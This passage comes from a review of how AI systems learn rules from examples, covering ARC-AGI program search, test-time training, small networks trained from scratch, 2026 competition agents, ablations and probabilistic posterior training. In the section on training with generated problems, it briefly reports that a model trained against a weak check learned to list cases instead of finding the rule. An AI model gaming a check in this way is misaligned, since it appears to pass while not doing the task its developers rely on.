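At least two other rules fit the three examples above. One is "drop the first number, then drop the smallest of the rest". Another is a patched version of the first hypothesis, "keep numbers above 4, or above 6 if the list starts with 6". On the new input [1, 2, 3, 9], the correct rule gives [2, 3, 9], while these two give [3, 9] and [9]. All three rules pass the checker, because it tests them only on the three examples.

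Generating more proposals does not solve this. If 10% of a model's proposals are correct and another 20% are wrong but fit the examples, a program that passes has a one in three chance of being right, however many the model writes. The result then depends on how the loop chooses among the passing programs. Choosing the shortest would reject the patched rule here, but would fail whenever the hidden rule has an exception. More examples would help, as would letting the solver choose a test such as [1, 2, 3, 9].

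The loop also cannot check a rule exactly when a computer cannot run it, as with the earlier rule about carnivorous plants. If one of the examples is wrong, step 3 will push the model to reproduce the mistake.

### Writing a program or predicting the answer

A model can also skip the program and predict the output directly. In *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning* (2024), Wen-Ding Li and colleagues trained networks of the same design on the same ARC-style problems, some to write programs and others to predict the output grid. The two kinds of network solved different puzzles. Programs worked better for exact calculations and for rules that combine several concepts, while direct prediction worked better for rules that depend on looser visual judgments.

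For example, "colour the shape with the most cells red" takes a few lines of code, which will count correctly on a grid of any size. A network that predicts the grid directly can easily miscount. But a rule such as "repair the damaged pattern" is harder to program, because the programmer has to define what counts as a pattern and as damage. A network may produce the right repair without these definitions, but its answer is harder to check because there is no program to run on the other examples.

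The two approaches can therefore complement each other. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), Case and Danger built AlexNot, a system with no neural network. It searches for the programs that best compress a puzzle's examples, guided by hand-written detectors for basic concepts. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation puzzles, using 30 seconds of processor time on each. They then combined it with NVARC, the neural system that had won the 2025 competition with 24.03%, and the combined system scored 31.53% on the competition leaderboard.

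If the two systems' successes were unrelated, the pair would solve about 34% of puzzles (1 − 0.76 × 0.87). The actual figure is close, which suggests that AlexNot was not just solving the same puzzles as NVARC. This comparison is rough because the three scores come from different sets of puzzles. The ARC rules allow two attempts at each test grid, which makes such combinations convenient.

### Training on the puzzle in front of the model

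In the loop above, the model keeps what it learns as text and programs. Test-time training instead puts it into the weights, by briefly training the model on the examples of the puzzle it is about to solve. Akyürek and colleagues studied this in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Abstract Reasoning* (2024). For a puzzle with three examples, the procedure is:

1. Start with a model that has already trained on similar puzzles.
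2. Hide the output of one example and use the other two as the prompt. This makes a practice puzzle with a known answer. Doing the same with each example in turn makes three.
3. Rotate or mirror all the grids in a practice puzzle in the same way, or swap their colours. The eight possible rotations and mirror images turn three practice puzzles into 24.
4. Train the model on these practice puzzles for a short time, usually changing only a small set of added weights.
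5. Have the model predict the real test output, often from several rotated versions of the puzzle, and take the most common answer.
6. Discard the changes before the next puzzle.

In the earlier puzzle with hollow squares, the first two examples fit either a rule to fill the large square or a rule to fill the left one. If step 2 hides the third example, a model that fills the left square gets that practice puzzle wrong, and training pushes it towards choosing by size. Training uses the examples to correct the weights, much as mismatches are used to correct a program.

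Akyürek and colleagues found that test-time training raised accuracy as much as sixfold over a model with ordinary fine-tuning alone. *ARC Prize 2025* credits the method with the top scores in both the 2024 and 2025 ARC Prize contests, and the top three entries in 2025 still built on it and combined several systems. NVARC, the 2025 winner, also relied heavily on artificially generated puzzles, so its score does not isolate the effect of test-time training.

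The trained model still predicts the answer directly instead of writing a program, so nobody can read the rule it has learned or run that rule on other cases. Training also requires access to the weights, which the users of most commercial models do not have.

### Learning from the puzzles alone

Some researchers train networks from random weights on ARC puzzles alone, instead of starting with a pretrained model.

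CompressARC, by Liao and Gu, has 76,000 parameters, hundreds of thousands of times fewer than a large language model, and trains on one puzzle at a time. It looks for the shortest description of the puzzle, including the missing output, on the principle that a short description is likely to capture the rule. According to *ARC Prize 2025*, it solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles, taking about 20 minutes for each on an ordinary graphics card, and 4% of ARC-AGI-2.

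Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model has seven million parameters and keeps a current answer and a separate set of working values. The network repeatedly updates the working values, then uses them to improve the answer, and repeats this cycle up to 16 times. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2.

In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde got almost the same result with a small transformer, which scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7% on ARC-AGI-2. Vakde trained it from scratch for an hour and a half on both the training and the evaluation puzzles, with the test outputs hidden.

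A system can evidently solve nearly half of ARC-AGI-1 without being trained on text. Early language models had far more world knowledge than such a system, so a lack of it is a poor explanation for their low scores.

But these networks do have prior assumptions. CompressARC's designers gave it a preference for short descriptions. Vakde's network learned from about a thousand puzzles, and Vakde notes that every concept needed for the evaluation puzzles also appears in the training puzzles. So the network had seen the concepts behind each rule, though not the rule itself. The experiments show that the necessary prior can be small and specialised and need not come from language.

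All three networks did much worse on ARC-AGI-2, which often combines several rules in one puzzle, scoring only 4% to 8%. The 76-million-parameter network scored 35.69% on the benchmark's public leaderboard in 2026, which suggests that training from scratch can produce higher scores than these.

### Systems from the 2026 competition

Frieder's strong 2026 entry went back to writing programs, using an open language model that runs offline. For each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, it uses several agents, which are copies of the model that can run code and act on the results. Each agent writes and tests its own programs in a separate workspace, which should keep one agent's early mistake from misleading all the others. Another component, the refiner, then inspects the agents' solutions and revises the candidate outputs.

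The ARC-AGI-3 games need a different procedure because the player has to produce its own examples. Frieder's agents try a few actions at a time to test a hypothesis about the rules. They save confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts in files, which remain available after the model's context (the text it can take in at once) fills up. The list of rejected hypotheses keeps the agent from testing the same wrong idea again. The system does not train weights on the games it is playing, so everything it learns about a game is in its files and current context.

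Other systems also preserve what they have learned. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox and co-authors won first place for the best paper by giving a model a complete history of what it had seen and done, and letting it search that history with code. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes a refiner that rereads the raw record of play, checks and combines the rules learned so far, and rewrites the agent's instructions and saved routines while the game continues. Across 25 games, 62% of the system's actions came from those saved routines.

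Some systems also add to this loop a deliberate search for cases where the current hypothesis fails. In OPINE-World, one agent plays the game while another rewrites a program that simulates it and looks for cases where the simulation is wrong. This search should counter the tendency to test mostly cases that the current hypothesis already covers. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists OPINE-World at 78.4% on the public games.

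Whether agents should share their findings depends on the task. Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, gave agents a shared folder and no fixed roles. On the public ARC-AGI-3 games, a team of communicating agents matched the success rate of four times as many independent agents, and the advantage grew with team size. Success rates were still low. Teams of Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents solved at most about 8% of tasks.

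Park and colleagues also found that independent agents may do better than agents that share ideas when computation is limited or when there is no clear measure of progress. Sharing probably helps in games because once one agent discovers what a button does, the others can skip many actions. If the agents can't tell whether an idea is an improvement, sharing it may only spread a mistake.

### Which parts of these systems matter?

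An ablation removes or changes one part of a system and measures how its score changes. Competition systems need ablations because a high score may come from only two of a system's ten parts. Frieder concludes that top scores come from many complementary choices in design, use and training, not from any single component. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models...?*, raises the problem about an earlier agent of his own. That agent wrote the game's rules as a program, regularly simplified the program, and checked it by replaying past moves exactly, so he could not tell from its score which of these had helped.

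Several comparisons suggest that hand-written guidance can make models perform worse. In June 2026, Tufa Labs led the ARC-AGI-3 contest with The Duck, a system in which a 27-billion-parameter model plays by writing and running Python. ARC Prize reports that hand-crafted tools made this model perform worse, and that Tufa Labs attributed its gains to better base models and to showing the model the board as an image as well as text. The third-placed entry could generate several candidate moves and choose between them, but its best run had these features turned off.

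In *Kepler* (2026), adding rules to control how the agent used its attempts and actions lowered its score by 3.77 points. In one game, the score fell from 82.16 to 14.29. If the total is an average over the 25 public games, that game alone accounts for about 2.7 of the lost points. The conditions of two of the new rules also combined to leave the agent with no permitted move. Turning some of the rules into warnings recovered 2.50 points. These figures come from a development set-up that did not enforce the official limits on actions, so they are useful for comparing versions of the system but are a poor guide to its official score.

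Testing predictions appears to help a lot. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) describes a harness in which the model must state what it expects each group of actions to do, so each group tests a prediction. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 85.1% on the public games with this harness, against 13.3% with the official one. Better memory explains only part of the difference, since OpenAI's two memory settings had raised the same model's score to 38.3%. The remaining 47 points came from some combination of stated predictions, a simulation of the game and other features, but the comparison does not separate their effects.

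The harness was also much simpler than its predecessor, which used six specialised agents with 1,821 lines of instructions and a 4,690-line checking program. The new version used one agent and 50 lines of instructions, and left the rest to general features of the software. For a model that can write good code, being required to test its ideas seems to matter more than detailed advice.

An agent that checks past moves still has to decide what to try next. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that could build useful programs that model the games but was unreliable at exploring and at comparing alternatives. One proposed improvement is to keep several programs for a game at once. Two programs that fit the past moves will usually predict different results for some action, and trying that action would show which one is wrong.

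Success on public games may not transfer to hidden ones either. The developer of the third-placed entry in June found that scores on the public games poorly predicted leaderboard scores.

### Training on generated problems

Software can help a model use the abilities it has, but developers can also train the model itself to find rules. Practice problems are easy to make because applying a rule is easier than finding one. A program picks a rule, such as "double every number", and applies it to random inputs. The model has to work out the rule from the input-output pairs alone, and the program's rule serves as the answer key.

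Chen and colleagues describe several methods of this kind. ItD has a language model generate data by deduction, then trains the model on the inductive problem with that data. CodeSeq trains models to find the formula behind a number sequence, first with worked solutions and then with reinforcement learning. Another system, SOAR, trains a model on records of its own searches for ARC programs, according to *ARC Prize 2025*. The trained model then searches in the same way, by proposing, testing and revising programs. Frieder also used reinforcement learning to train the weights for one of the selected entries in each contest.

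Designing the reward is the difficult part. Chen and colleagues note that the models developers normally use to score answers have trouble giving useful feedback when several rules are valid answers to one problem. A program can score a rule by running it on the examples, but Helff and colleagues' experiment showed that training against a weak check can teach a model to list the cases instead of finding the rule.

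The gain can also be narrow, as when Liu and colleagues trained a model only to state rules and its direct predictions got worse.

### Problems with known uncertainty

Most generated problems have one right answer, but everyday induction often shows only how likely an answer is. Suppose a player is equally likely to be strong or weak. Strong players win 80% of their matches, and weak players win 40%. The probability of two wins followed by a loss is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128 for a strong player and 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.096 for a weak one. A player with those results has a 57% chance of being strong, so training a model to answer "strong" would teach it to be far too confident.

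Zhang and colleagues developed a way to produce such answers in bulk, which they call Program-based Posterior Training:

1. A language model writes a short scenario, such as a series of matches between teams, with questions about it.
2. A language model turns the scenario into a probabilistic program, which states how likely each hidden fact is and how the observations depend on it.
3. A computer runs Bayesian inference on the program to calculate a probability for every possible answer.
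4. A second, smaller model trains on the scenario, the question and those probabilities.

The resulting dataset has 14,912 scenarios and 59,633 questions about sport, healthcare and general subjects. Answers are on a scale from 0 to 100. If pₖ is the program's probability for answer k and p̂ₖ is the model's, training minimises

L = −Σ pₖ log p̂ₖ.

This is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the program's, so it penalises false certainty as well as a wrong best guess.

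Zhang and colleagues trained two models from 2024, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B, and tested them on patterns of evidence absent from training, such as a player who wins consistently but loses one match. The models' estimates were much closer to the programs' than before training. A model trained only on sport also improved on healthcare, and training on all the subjects helped further. Learning the full set of probabilities worked better than learning only the average answer.

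In one test, Zhang and colleagues edited a scenario step by step, each time adding to the evidence that a player called Jamal was strong. The original Llama model's estimate of his strength levelled off towards the end, while the trained model's kept rising by one or two per cent a step, which was closer to what the program calculated.

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, a far larger model, did worse on these problems than even the untrained Llama. This is partly because the correct answer is defined as whatever the program calculates, and a language model wrote the program. Gemini's answers could rest on different but reasonable assumptions about how often strong teams lose. Zhang and colleagues therefore also compared the models' answers with people's judgments about sporting scenarios, and training brought the models closer to those too.

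### Do the gains carry over?

The probabilistic training transferred to some outside tests. Zhang and colleagues report better estimates and better calibration across seven benchmarks, one of numerical estimation and six with multiple-choice questions. Better calibration means that the models' confidence more closely matched how often they were right. This improvement remained useful alongside temperature scaling, a standard correction that rescales a model's confidence after training. However, a model could get better at judging uncertainty without getting better at finding an exact rule for lists or grids.

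Program search can work in new subjects if someone supplies the right building blocks. Case and Danger adapted AlexNot to look for differential equations, which describe how quantities change, and it rediscovered known equations in physics, the life sciences and business from sparse, noisy measurements. Park and colleagues' communicating agents also did well outside the games, beating the best known score for packing irregular shapes and producing the smallest known program of its kind for recognising handwritten digits. In both tasks, every attempt gets a numerical score, so an agent can tell immediately whether an idea helped.

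That condition limits most of these methods. *ARC Prize 2025* observed that the refinement harnesses of the time were specific to one domain, and that a general version would need a checker or an environment that gives feedback. It also found that such a harness helps only if the underlying model already has enough knowledge of the subject. Jhaveri and colleagues' method of training models to seek counterexamples is a partial exception, since their smaller model also improved at competition maths.
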